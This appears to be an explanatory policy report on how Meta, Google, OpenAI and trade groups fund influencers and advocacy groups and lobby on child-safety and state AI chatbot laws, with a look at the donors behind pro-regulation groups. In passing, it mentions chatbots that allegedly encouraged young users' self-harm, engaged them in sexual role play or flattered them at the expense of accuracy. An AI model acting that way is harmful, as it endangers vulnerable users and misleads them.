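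A more relevant 2024 study, funded by Facebook Research, found no significant difference between Instagram users and non-users in anxiety, depression or loneliness. According to its conflict-of-interest statement, the funder had no role in the design, analysis or decision to publish. TTP did not examine the studies' methods or judge their conclusions. Michelle Kuppersmith, who heads TTP's parent organisation, inferred a motive in Campaign for Accountability's *Inside Meta's Spin Machine on Kids and Social Media* (2025), saying that Meta's tactics "appear reverse-engineered" to justify its pursuit of young users.

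In August 2026, Meta settled states' claims that its products are addictive and harm children, for up to $17.1 billion, according to OPB's *Why Meta's settlement could be an 'inflection point'* (2026). The technology newsletter Platformer reported that the settlement includes an "independent social media research foundation" and that Meta will share data with it from users who consent.

### Influencers and doctors

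Tech Transparency Project's *Meta Deploys 'Momfluencers' to Counter Child Safety Criticism*, published on 20 May 2026, is mostly about advertising. TTP reviewed social media posts from 2024 onwards and found hundreds of parent influencers promoting Teen Accounts or Screen Smart, Meta's series of events for parents. The events offered catered food, as well as photo stations and small recording studios where guests could easily produce posts.

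TTP put the Instagram posts' total views at 276 million, using figures from the analytics platform Zelf. One person may have viewed the posts many times, and some of the posts may not have been paid for. TTP said that "many" of the influencers had disclosed a paid partnership. In *Meta's campaign to promote scrutinized youth safety features*, Duffy reported for CNN that Meta had sponsored hundreds of influencers, more than TTP's count establishes.

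Sadie Robertson Huff, a reality television star with more than five million followers, called Teen Accounts "absolutely incredible" in a video with a small paid-partnership notice. Other influencers disclosed their ties to Meta only with the hashtag #MetaPartner. TTP said it was unclear whether such hashtags met Federal Trade Commission guidelines.

TTP also identified 11 doctors, psychologists and therapists who had partnerships with Meta and promoted Teen Accounts. Another five doctors and professors had spoken at Meta's events, which TTP took as a sign that they had received speaking fees. This inference is uncertain. One psychologist had listed Meta among her speaking engagements, but her representatives told TTP after publication that the company had never paid her and that the listing was wrong.

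Accounts differ on how closely Meta controlled the messages. One medical influencer, who had signed a nondisclosure agreement and spoke anonymously, said Meta edited the script for a paid post. The influencer had wanted to acknowledge parents' concerns about social media's negative effects, "and that was a no". Hina Talib, a pediatrician who made one paid post, told TTP that she received talking points but refused to use them. Meta told CNN that it did not mandate the details of Robertson Huff's post. All three accounts could be true if Meta gave some influencers more freedom than others.

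The anonymous influencer was also sure that Instagram had boosted the post, because it drew millions more views than usual. Katie Paul, TTP's director, told Duffy that several doctors' posts had shown similar jumps. She pointed out that Meta, unlike other advertisers, controls the algorithm that helps determine how many people see a post. The jumps are some evidence of a boost, but ordinary paid advertising could also produce them, and TTP cited no internal data from Instagram.

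The influencers were telling parents that Teen Accounts would make their children safer, but in May 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that the accounts "fail spectacularly" to keep out content about sex, alcohol and drugs. TTP later found that they exposed minors to violent videos. Meta then updated its content restrictions. Its spokesperson Nkechi Nneji said the company "proudly" works with parents and creators to publicise its controls, and accused critics of being "more interested in headlines than actually helping families".

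### From Teen Accounts to app-store bills

Some of the influencers later supported legislation. Meta has spent millions of dollars lobbying for child-safety bills that would put the main duty on other companies. The bills would make Apple's and Google's app stores verify users' ages and get parents' consent before minors download apps. Utah, Texas, Louisiana and Alabama have passed versions, and Congress has been considering a federal one.

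Apple and Google object that age checks in app stores would require them to collect sensitive information from everyone, including adults using harmless apps. Desmarais, in *Meta accused of using "momfluencers" to shape child safety narrative amid scrutiny*, reported experts' objection that the checks would leave addictive features such as infinite scroll in place.

TTP found that two influencers who had attended Screen Smart events in 2024 with financial support from Meta published newspaper articles backing these bills in early 2026. Justine Young wrote in the *Sacramento Bee* and Janice Robinson-Celeste in the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution*. Neither mentioned her earlier relationship with Meta. Young told CNN that she had not been compensated for her article and so saw no need to disclose the relationship. Robinson-Celeste's magazine said that the opinions were her own and that nobody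 had paid her to write the piece.

Other influencers had closer links to lobbying. Shannon Bird, a Utah influencer who had earlier promoted Teen Accounts for Meta, wrote a newspaper article urging other states to copy Utah's app-store law. She also took part in a Meta-sponsored session at a conference for state officials, and posted that she was "honored to represent @meta". In Texas, Kristen Gardiner urged her followers to contact lawmakers in support of the state's bill. She disclosed a partnership with the Digital Childhood Alliance, but not her own earlier ties to Meta. Bloomberg later reported that Meta was funding the alliance.

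TTP called this a "political astroturf operation". The two 2026 articles are weak evidence for that charge, because a paid event more than a year earlier does not show that Meta commissioned them. The evidence of payment is better for several college athletes who posted in favour of app-store age checks, because their posts carried paid-partnership labels or hashtags. Readers could therefore see who was paying for this political advocacy. Meta told CNN that it had chosen to promote athletes who shared its belief that social media bans could harm young people like them.

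### The Sydney "Instagram Safety Camp"

The Tech Transparency Project's *Inside Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws*, published on 18 August 2026, looked for the same tactics in countries that had passed or were considering bans on social media for children. It compared the dates of Meta's events and sponsored posts with the timing of each country's political debate.

The opening example is the "Instagram Safety Camp" that Meta held beside Sydney Harbour in July 2025, five months before Australia's social media ban for under-16s took effect. Meta invited dozens of parenting influencers to the event, which had tents, scout badges and s'mores. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety, told them that blanket bans push teenagers "into places that are less safe". Tammin Sursok, an actress with 1.3 million followers, later praised Instagram's efforts to protect teenagers and added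 the hashtag #instagrampartner.

Sinha argued against bans, but the influencers' posts that TTP quoted mostly praised Teen Accounts. TTP took these posts to imply that regulation was unnecessary. That reading is reasonable given the timing, though Meta would also want parents to use a new safety product in countries with no bill pending.

Some funded groups argued against bans directly. Brent Carey, who runs Netsafe, a Meta-funded online-safety group in New Zealand, opposed a ban for under-16s in a 2024 newspaper article that did not mention the funding. Netsafe replied that it discloses its funders in its organisational reports and that Meta had neither commissioned nor approved the article. ReachOut Australia, a Meta-funded youth mental health service that took part in the Sydney event, said that no partner reviews what it publishes.

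Meta gave its fullest account of these arrangements in response to this report. It said it had held more than 40 events globally since 2024 and works with influencers because parents trust them. It acknowledged giving the influencers "suggestions on how to be accurate about specific product features". Its contracts with them include confidentiality terms, which it called common in the industry. Meta said every paid partnership was clearly disclosed and that it had "never directed a partner to advocate a particular point of view".

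Paul told *The Guardian* that Meta's use of paid messengers showed it knew "the brand has become a problem", according to The Next Web's *A watchdog says Meta pays influencers to fight teen bans worldwide*. In Campaign for Accountability's *Meta's Global Playbook for Fighting Child Safety Laws* (2026), Kuppersmith warned governments about a "façade of parental support". TTP did not measure what parents in these countries think. A Meta-commissioned survey in New Zealand found that 57% of parents would prefer to decide when their under-16s could use social media, but Meta had an obvious interest in that result.

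TTP did not show that the campaigns changed any law. Indonesia and Malaysia brought in their bans, and the United Arab Emirates set a minimum age of 15. France's Constitutional Council blocked a ban, but on free-expression grounds.

### Tax filings and groups that fight bills

TTP's three reports give few amounts for Meta's gifts. Issue One, an American political reform group, found some in tax filings, which it described in *New tax documents detail how Big Tech underwrites advocacy efforts*. Some of the money was traceable because NetChoice, as a nonprofit, has to report its grants.

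| Recipient | Funder and amount | Share of recipient's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot Voices | NetChoice, $580,000 in 2024 | More than 75% of about $740,000 |
| Stop Child Predators Coalition | NetChoice, $210,000 in 2023 | 100% |
| Stop Child Predators Partnership | Meta, $125,410 over 2023 and 2024 | 99.9% |

Patriot Voices is the clearest case of a group that received technology-industry money while fighting a child-safety bill. Former senator Rick Santorum and his wife founded it in 2012 as a social welfare organisation. It has opposed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill that would give children and parents more control over addictive features and recommendations. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in 2024. NetChoice gave Patriot Voices more money in 2024 than it gave any other nonprofit. The filings do not show whether the money paid specifically for work against the bill,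 or whether the group would have opposed it anyway.

Meta provided almost all the funding for the Stop Child Predators Partnership, a charity whose lobbying arm is the coalition of the same name. The source of the coalition's $95,000 in 2024 is unknown, so NetChoice's confirmed share of its funding over two years is about 70%. Issue One presented all three groups as examples of how technology money helps to weaken regulation. But the only legislation it linked to the two Stop Child Predators groups would increase criminal penalties and monitoring for people who commit sexual offences against children. Both groups depended heavily on technology money, but the figures don't show that either used it to oppose rules for platforms.

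### The National PTA's break and the Reuters investigation

In February 2026 the National PTA told its members that it would no longer seek funding from Meta. It cited "heightened public scrutiny and legal cases", according to Tech Transparency Project's *National PTA Cuts Ties with Meta* (2026). TTP wrote that the decision "followed" its August 2025 report but did not say the report caused it.

The report probably added to the scrutiny, but the PTA was under other pressure too. ParentsSOS and another parent group, Smartphone-Free Childhood US, had been urging it to end the partnership since spring 2025, as they said in Fairplay's *Survivor Parents Commend the National PTA's Decision to End Meta Partnership* (2026). A trial over harm to young users was also under way in California. The Next Web's *Meta and Google fund the kids groups they cite back at regulators* suggests the verdict in that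 trial prompted the break, but the jury did not reach a verdict until March.

The parent groups also asked the PTA to drop Discord, Google and TikTok. All three had helped fund grants and products that National PTA (2025) announced two months before it broke with Meta.

In May 2026 Reuters published an investigation into other trusted children's organisations, which KSL ran under the title *Meta and Google fund US kids' groups*. The investigation drew on thousands of pages of company documents made public through lawsuits, and it did not mention TTP's work. Reuters reported that Google had paid *Highlights*, a children's magazine, at least $5 million and had sponsored Sesame Workshop, the maker of *Sesame Street*. Both Google and Meta had sponsored the Girl Scouts. In a 2018 draft, Meta researchers suggested an alliance in which a third party could "vouch for" the company's approach to claims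 that its products were addictive. Meta said it never acted on the idea.

Google told Reuters it prioritises young users' well-being and called any suggestion otherwise "simply wrong". Sesame Workshop said Google executives had advised it before work on its materials began but had no control over them. Meta said it played only a limited role in designing the Girl Scouts' lessons, and the Girl Scouts did not respond.

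These sponsorships paid for lessons, and Reuters did not report that any of the organisations had lobbied on a bill. Tiffany Munzer, lead author of the American Academy of Pediatrics' 2026 guidelines on digital media, thought some of the safety advice was important for families but said companies should also change their products, for example by dropping the algorithmic recommendations that keep children on their devices.

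## 2025 and 2026: the same groups and state AI laws

The Tech Transparency Project (TTP) does not appear to have published an investigation of groups lobbying against state AI bills. TTP sorts its work online under Facebook, Google, Apple, Amazon and crypto, with no heading for AI companies. The top stories on its site from June to October 2026 covered apps that make fake nude images, child sexual abuse material in advertisements on Meta's platforms, Meta's campaign against social media bans, and YouTube channels run by Iranians under US sanctions. The evidence that groups in its child-safety reports also oppose AI laws therefore comes from combining TTP's funding data with reporting by others.

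Three of the seven organisations in TTP's 2023 report, Chamber of Progress, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), opposed a California bill on chatbots for children in 2025. A fourth, NetChoice, lobbied that year against a New York bill on the most advanced AI models, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025). That bill would require developers to adopt protocols against worst-case outcomes, such as a model helping to develop deadly weapons.

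### California's AB 1064

The California bill, AB 1064 or the Leading Ethical AI Development (LEAD) for Kids Act, concerned companion chatbots, which are AI systems designed to hold continuing, human-like personal conversations. It would have barred companies from offering these chatbots to children unless they were "not foreseeably capable" of harmful conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or having sexual exchanges (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Tech Policy Press). According to Governing, companies would also have had to stop their chatbots from telling children what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or safety.

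Both chambers passed the bill in September 2025. Its author, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, credited public anger over lawsuits and news reports alleging that chatbots had helped young users take their own lives or engaged in sexual role play with them.

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill alongside the three technology associations. So did the American Innovators Network, a new coalition of AI start-ups and entrepreneurs. Two large investors in start-ups, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the incubator Y Combinator, led the coalition.

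The opponents mainly objected that the bill covered far more than companion chatbots. Adam Kovacevich, head of Chamber of Progress, wrote in the *Times of San Diego*, "You'd be hard-pressed to find an AI tool that doesn't fit that definition." He argued that companies would hesitate to build educational tools for children. CCIA's Megan Stokes told *Governing* that the bill might cover home virtual assistants, which she considered harmless. The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter rules, wanted a companion chatbot law to cover assistants such as Alexa, so tighter drafting would not have settled the policy disagreement over them.

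CCIA also objected to the bill's "subjective" standards. Its state policy manager, Aodhan Downey, said the rule against "prioritizing validation of the user's beliefs" over accuracy could lead to many lawsuits. This objection has some merit. Courts have since kept parts of California's design code on hold for vagueness, and a company might struggle to show when a chatbot's sympathy became excessive validation.

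The advertisements against AB 1064 were blunter, predicting harm to schools as a certainty although the prediction rested on a disputed reading of the bill's definition. Lima-Strong found in Meta's library of political advertisements that the American Innovators Network had spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 advertisements about California politics. Over two dozen attacked AB 1064, warning that it would "hurt classrooms" and block "the tools students and teachers need". Others urged lawmakers to "stand with Little Tech". TechNet spent roughly $10,000 on over a dozen advertisements against the bill, with similar warnings about teachers.

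Spending on lobbyists was higher. In the first half of 2025, Chamber of Progress and TechNet each reported spending nearly $200,000 to lobby the California legislature, CCIA $60,000 and the American Innovators Network $40,000. On the other side, the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media reported over $94,000 and Tech Oversight California $1,500. These totals cover several bills and exclude the final weeks of the session, when lobbying was probably heaviest.

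Some of the opponents preferred another bill, SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla. It would require companies to tell users that they were talking to an AI if they might otherwise be misled. Companies would also need a protocol for conversations about suicide and "reasonable measures" to keep chatbots from steering minors towards sexual conduct. Several industry groups had first opposed SB 243, then supported it after winning amendments that removed outside audits and exempted some video games and smart speakers. Common Sense Media, the Tech Oversight Project and the California branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics withdrew their support in response.

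The industry was divided, however. TechNet still had "concerns" about SB 243, and the American Innovators Network asked Governor Gavin Newsom to veto both bills, arguing that small companies could not afford the lawsuits.

Newsom vetoed AB 1064 in October 2025 and signed SB 243. OpenAI's lobbyists had also opposed the vetoed bill, according to KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*. The result suited CCIA and Chamber of Progress, but it does not show how much their lobbying mattered, since Newsom's office had helped shape the late amendments to SB 243. People injured by a violation of SB 243 can still sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to the summary of existing law in the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1119*.

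The associations' success was also partly temporary. In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 1119, or Adam's Law. According to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the law requires companies that run companion chatbots to have procedures for users in crisis and to offer tools for parents. It also requires outside child-safety audits, the kind of check that legislators had cut from SB 243 a year earlier.

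### What TTP's database misses

TTP's database lists groups that Google, Meta, Amazon and Apple have disclosed funding. The table compares the database's coverage with the known backers of three opponents of AB 1064. If one of the four companies belongs to an association, the database probably lists that association, but it may not, because each company decides what to disclose.

| Opponent of AB 1064 | Known backers among the four companies | Known backers outside the database |
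|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Amazon, Apple, Google | Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI |
| TechNet | Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta | OpenAI |
| American Innovators Network | None reported | Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator |

The database can show only some of the older associations' backers. It can link Chamber of Progress to Google, but not to OpenAI or to Andreessen Horowitz, which Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) names as a member. A search for the American Innovators Network would probably find nothing, and a user might wrongly conclude that the network had no large backers.

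TTP could add OpenAI and the venture firms to the database, but its method would work only if they published lists of recipients, as the older companies do. Public filings show more when the money goes into elections. Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) found in federal records that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave $12.5 million to Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light regulation of AI. No comparable figure is available for their firm's support of the American Innovators Network.

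OpenAI's next move in California also would not have appeared in the database. A few months after the veto, the company joined Common Sense Media, its former opponent, in proposing a ballot measure called the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. KQED reported that the measure would require companies to identify young users, block emotional manipulation and advertising aimed at children, and undergo independent annual audits. The state attorney general would enforce it. EPIC (2026) and other groups asked OpenAI to withdraw the measure, arguing that its protections were too narrow and that it would limit families' ability to sue.

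The Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition campaigned for these protections. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI*, citing the *San Francisco Standard*, reported that some people involved in the coalition were surprised to learn that OpenAI was funding it. Gizmodo called the funding secret, but OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a California campaign finance form signed on 8 January, describes the coalition as "sponsored by OpenAI". The company had therefore disclosed its role to the state, but that does not address the participants' complaint that nobody had told them.

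### Google and the chatbot bills in other states

SB 243 showed that an industry can gain as much by amending a bill as by defeating it. In early 2026, Colorado, Hawaii, Arizona, Georgia, Nebraska and Idaho considered chatbot bills that closely resembled a law Oregon had just passed, but with new limits on companies' obligations. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* compared the bills and found three main differences from Oregon's law.

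All the bills except Georgia's exempted chatbots housed within another service, so Meta and Google might not have to comply for some popular products. The bills also restricted lawsuits, and the most restrictive left enforcement to the state attorney general alone. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition, a group that favours AI regulation, said that many attorneys general lack the staff for the job. The bills also limited when a company must apply their protections for children. Hawaii's required "actual knowledge or reasonable certainty" that a user was a minor. Arizona's covered only minors who held accounts, so a company might not have to give extra protection to a child who used a chatbot without registering.

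Google publicly supported the bills in Hawaii, Nebraska and Arizona, and its representative suggested changes to the Hawaii text at a hearing in March 2026. This is direct evidence that Google tried to shape one bill, but the case that it coordinated all six is circumstantial, based on their similar wording. Neither Google nor the bills' sponsors answered Transformer's questions about who had written the exemptions. Legislators often copy one another's bills, but several states added similar exemptions that they could not have copied from the Oregon law, which lacked them.

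Koustubh Bagchi of Chamber of Progress said he had not seen a model bill, but that Google had been "consistent on what they want to see" when working with lawmakers. His association, which has Google as a member and receives some of its funding from the company, took a different public position from Google's on the Hawaii bill, criticising its test for identifying minors. Bagchi argued that the test could push companies into checking ages or collecting more data about users.

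Colorado, Hawaii, Idaho and Nebraska are now among 12 states with companion chatbot laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *What 12 State Companion Bot Laws Demand of AI Providers*. Every law except Hawaii's exempts chatbots used for business or other narrow purposes, such as a limited video game feature. Google's involvement in Hawaii therefore did not secure that exemption.

### The industry's case against state AI laws

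CCIA set out the industry's argument in a survey of state AI legislation released on 1 December 2026. Nearly every state with an active session that year introduced AI bills, according to *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026). CCIA accepted that the bills addressed "legitimate concerns" but objected to broad definitions, complex compliance duties and wide liability. It warned that differing definitions, obligations and enforcement standards raise costs and create legal uncertainty for companies working across state lines. Stokes, its state policy director, called for "a consistent national approach". Depending on how Congress wrote it, this could mean preemption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject.

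Evidence of this variety also comes from outside the associations. Gluck and Fryc's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counted nearly 100 chatbot bills introduced in the states in 2026 and described the rules as increasingly fragmented. But most bills never become law, and those that do can overlap. All 12 companion chatbot laws require companies to tell users clearly that they are communicating with an AI, which a company could do with one notice everywhere. Laws that differ are expensive to track, but they conflict only if obeying one means breaking another. CCIA's announcement gave no example of such a conflict and no estimate of the cost.

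The complaint about definitions is better supported. Most of the 12 laws cover only chatbots that have human-like features and sustain a relationship over several conversations. Those in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any non-exempt bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", which could describe many general assistants. Yet companies do not always oppose bills in these states. Google, for example, supported one in Nebraska.

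The two sides disagree most sharply about liability. CCIA objects to proposals that would hold developers liable for what users do or what an AI system produces. Families who say a chatbot harmed their child want the right to sue developers, and at least seven had sued OpenAI by March 2026, according to EPIC. A uniform national law would not resolve this dispute, because Congress would still have to decide who can sue.

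The associations also disagree about which companies a law should cover. CCIA (2025) objected that SB 53, California's law on the most powerful AI models, inappropriately focused on large developers. The American Innovators Network complained that the chatbot bills would hurt small developers. Each argument may be sound for its own bill, but a law that satisfied both objections would cover few companies.

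### The donors behind groups that want AI laws

Opponents of AI regulation have also questioned who funds its supporters. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (22 April 2026) examined two nonprofits that promote AI safety bills in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. One is Encode AI, which the activist Sneha Revanur founded in 2020. The other is the Secure AI Project. Its leader, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker backed by the Facebook co-founder and Democratic donor Dustin Moskovitz.

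The charge of ideological funding is stronger against Encode, whose donors are partly known. Revanur said in 2023 that its main funders were the philanthropies of Pierre Omidyar, whom the article calls a liberal billionaire. The Washington Examiner's earlier article, *Organizations with strong ties to the Left influenced AI policy*, also listed $100,000 from the Heising-Simons Foundation, which two Democratic donors run. The charge of secrecy fits the Secure AI Project better, since it does not publicly disclose its donors. Beckstead's career suggests possible sources of its money but does not prove that any former employer gave it a grant.

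The Washington Examiner also described how the groups worked. They hired the same law firm to lobby in Nebraska and spent nearly $50,000 there between January and mid-March. Days after the groups registered their lobbyists, a Republican introduced a bill requiring safety plans from companies that operate AI chatbots. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Republican Representative Doug Fiefia, who introduced an AI safety bill days later. The groups also commissioned polls and used the results to win over voters. In Tennessee, they campaigned under the name Tennesseans for AI Safety.

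The shared law firm and similar bills are good evidence that the two groups coordinated. The timing of the lobbyist registrations is weaker evidence that the groups caused the bills, because lobbyists commonly register just before a session begins. The contribution to Fiefia shows a closer relationship, but Encode may have been supporting a legislator who already agreed with it. TTP's critics could make the same objection about timing to some of TTP's own inferences from the dates of Meta's events.

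Adam Billen, Encode's co-executive director, replied that the group is nonpartisan and works "at every level of government, across both parties". The Secure AI Project said it was proud to support legislators from both parties, and suggested that officials sought its help because the public overwhelmingly favours "responsible guardrails". Working with Republicans counters the suggestion that the groups serve one party, but neither quoted reply addressed the donors.

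OpenAI had pursued similar suspicions in court by subpoenaing Encode and other small groups that had criticised its plan to adopt a for-profit structure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was "transparency in terms of who funded these organizations", including whether their backers held stakes in competitors. The groups denied any ties to Elon Musk or Meta.

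Such inferences can be badly wrong. OpenAI saw a possible link to Musk, the head of Tesla, because the chair of one group lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place, LLC. The owners, an elderly couple, told the *San Francisco Standard* that they had named the company after the street's former name, The Decoder reported.

### One disclosure standard for both sides

A common disclosure rule could cover the basic facts. Any group that lobbies on a bill could name its main funders and the amounts they gave, then name the funders again when it testifies, advertises or publishes an opinion article. Under that rule, the American Innovators Network would have to disclose how much Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator contribute, and the Secure AI Project would have to name its donors for the first time. Chamber of Progress would have to add amounts to its list of members. OpenAI would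 have to disclose its funding to the people it recruits as well as to the state.

The rule would also apply to the investigators. Omidyar Network funds the Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog, and the Tech Oversight Project, a campaign group, and gives grants to the news outlet Tech Policy Press. Other Omidyar philanthropies have supported Encode, a lobbying organisation. All four are active on technology regulation, but their links to the same donor do not show that they coordinate, any more than Google's membership of several associations shows that it writes their letters. Lima-Strong's article in Tech Policy Press offers a practical model because it disclosed the outlet's Omidyar grants where it mentioned the foundation.

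Even if all funders had to disclose the same information, some would have a greater financial interest in the laws than others. OpenAI and Google sell chatbots and would have to obey the laws they lobby on, so a weaker law can save them money directly. A foundation usually has no such product, though its founder may own shares in technology companies. O'Leary's question about stakes in competitors is reasonable to ask donors on either side. Ideology matters too, but a donor's politics are harder to define in a rule than a payment or a shareholding.

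Funding disclosure would also miss much of what happened in Hawaii, where the important fact was Google's role in wording a bill. Issue One, which studied the industry's influence on state privacy laws, recommends more transparency about who drafts legislation. Such a rule would cover Google's suggested amendments and any text that Encode supplied in Utah. Common Sense Media already met part of that standard on AB 1064 by publicly co-sponsoring the bill.
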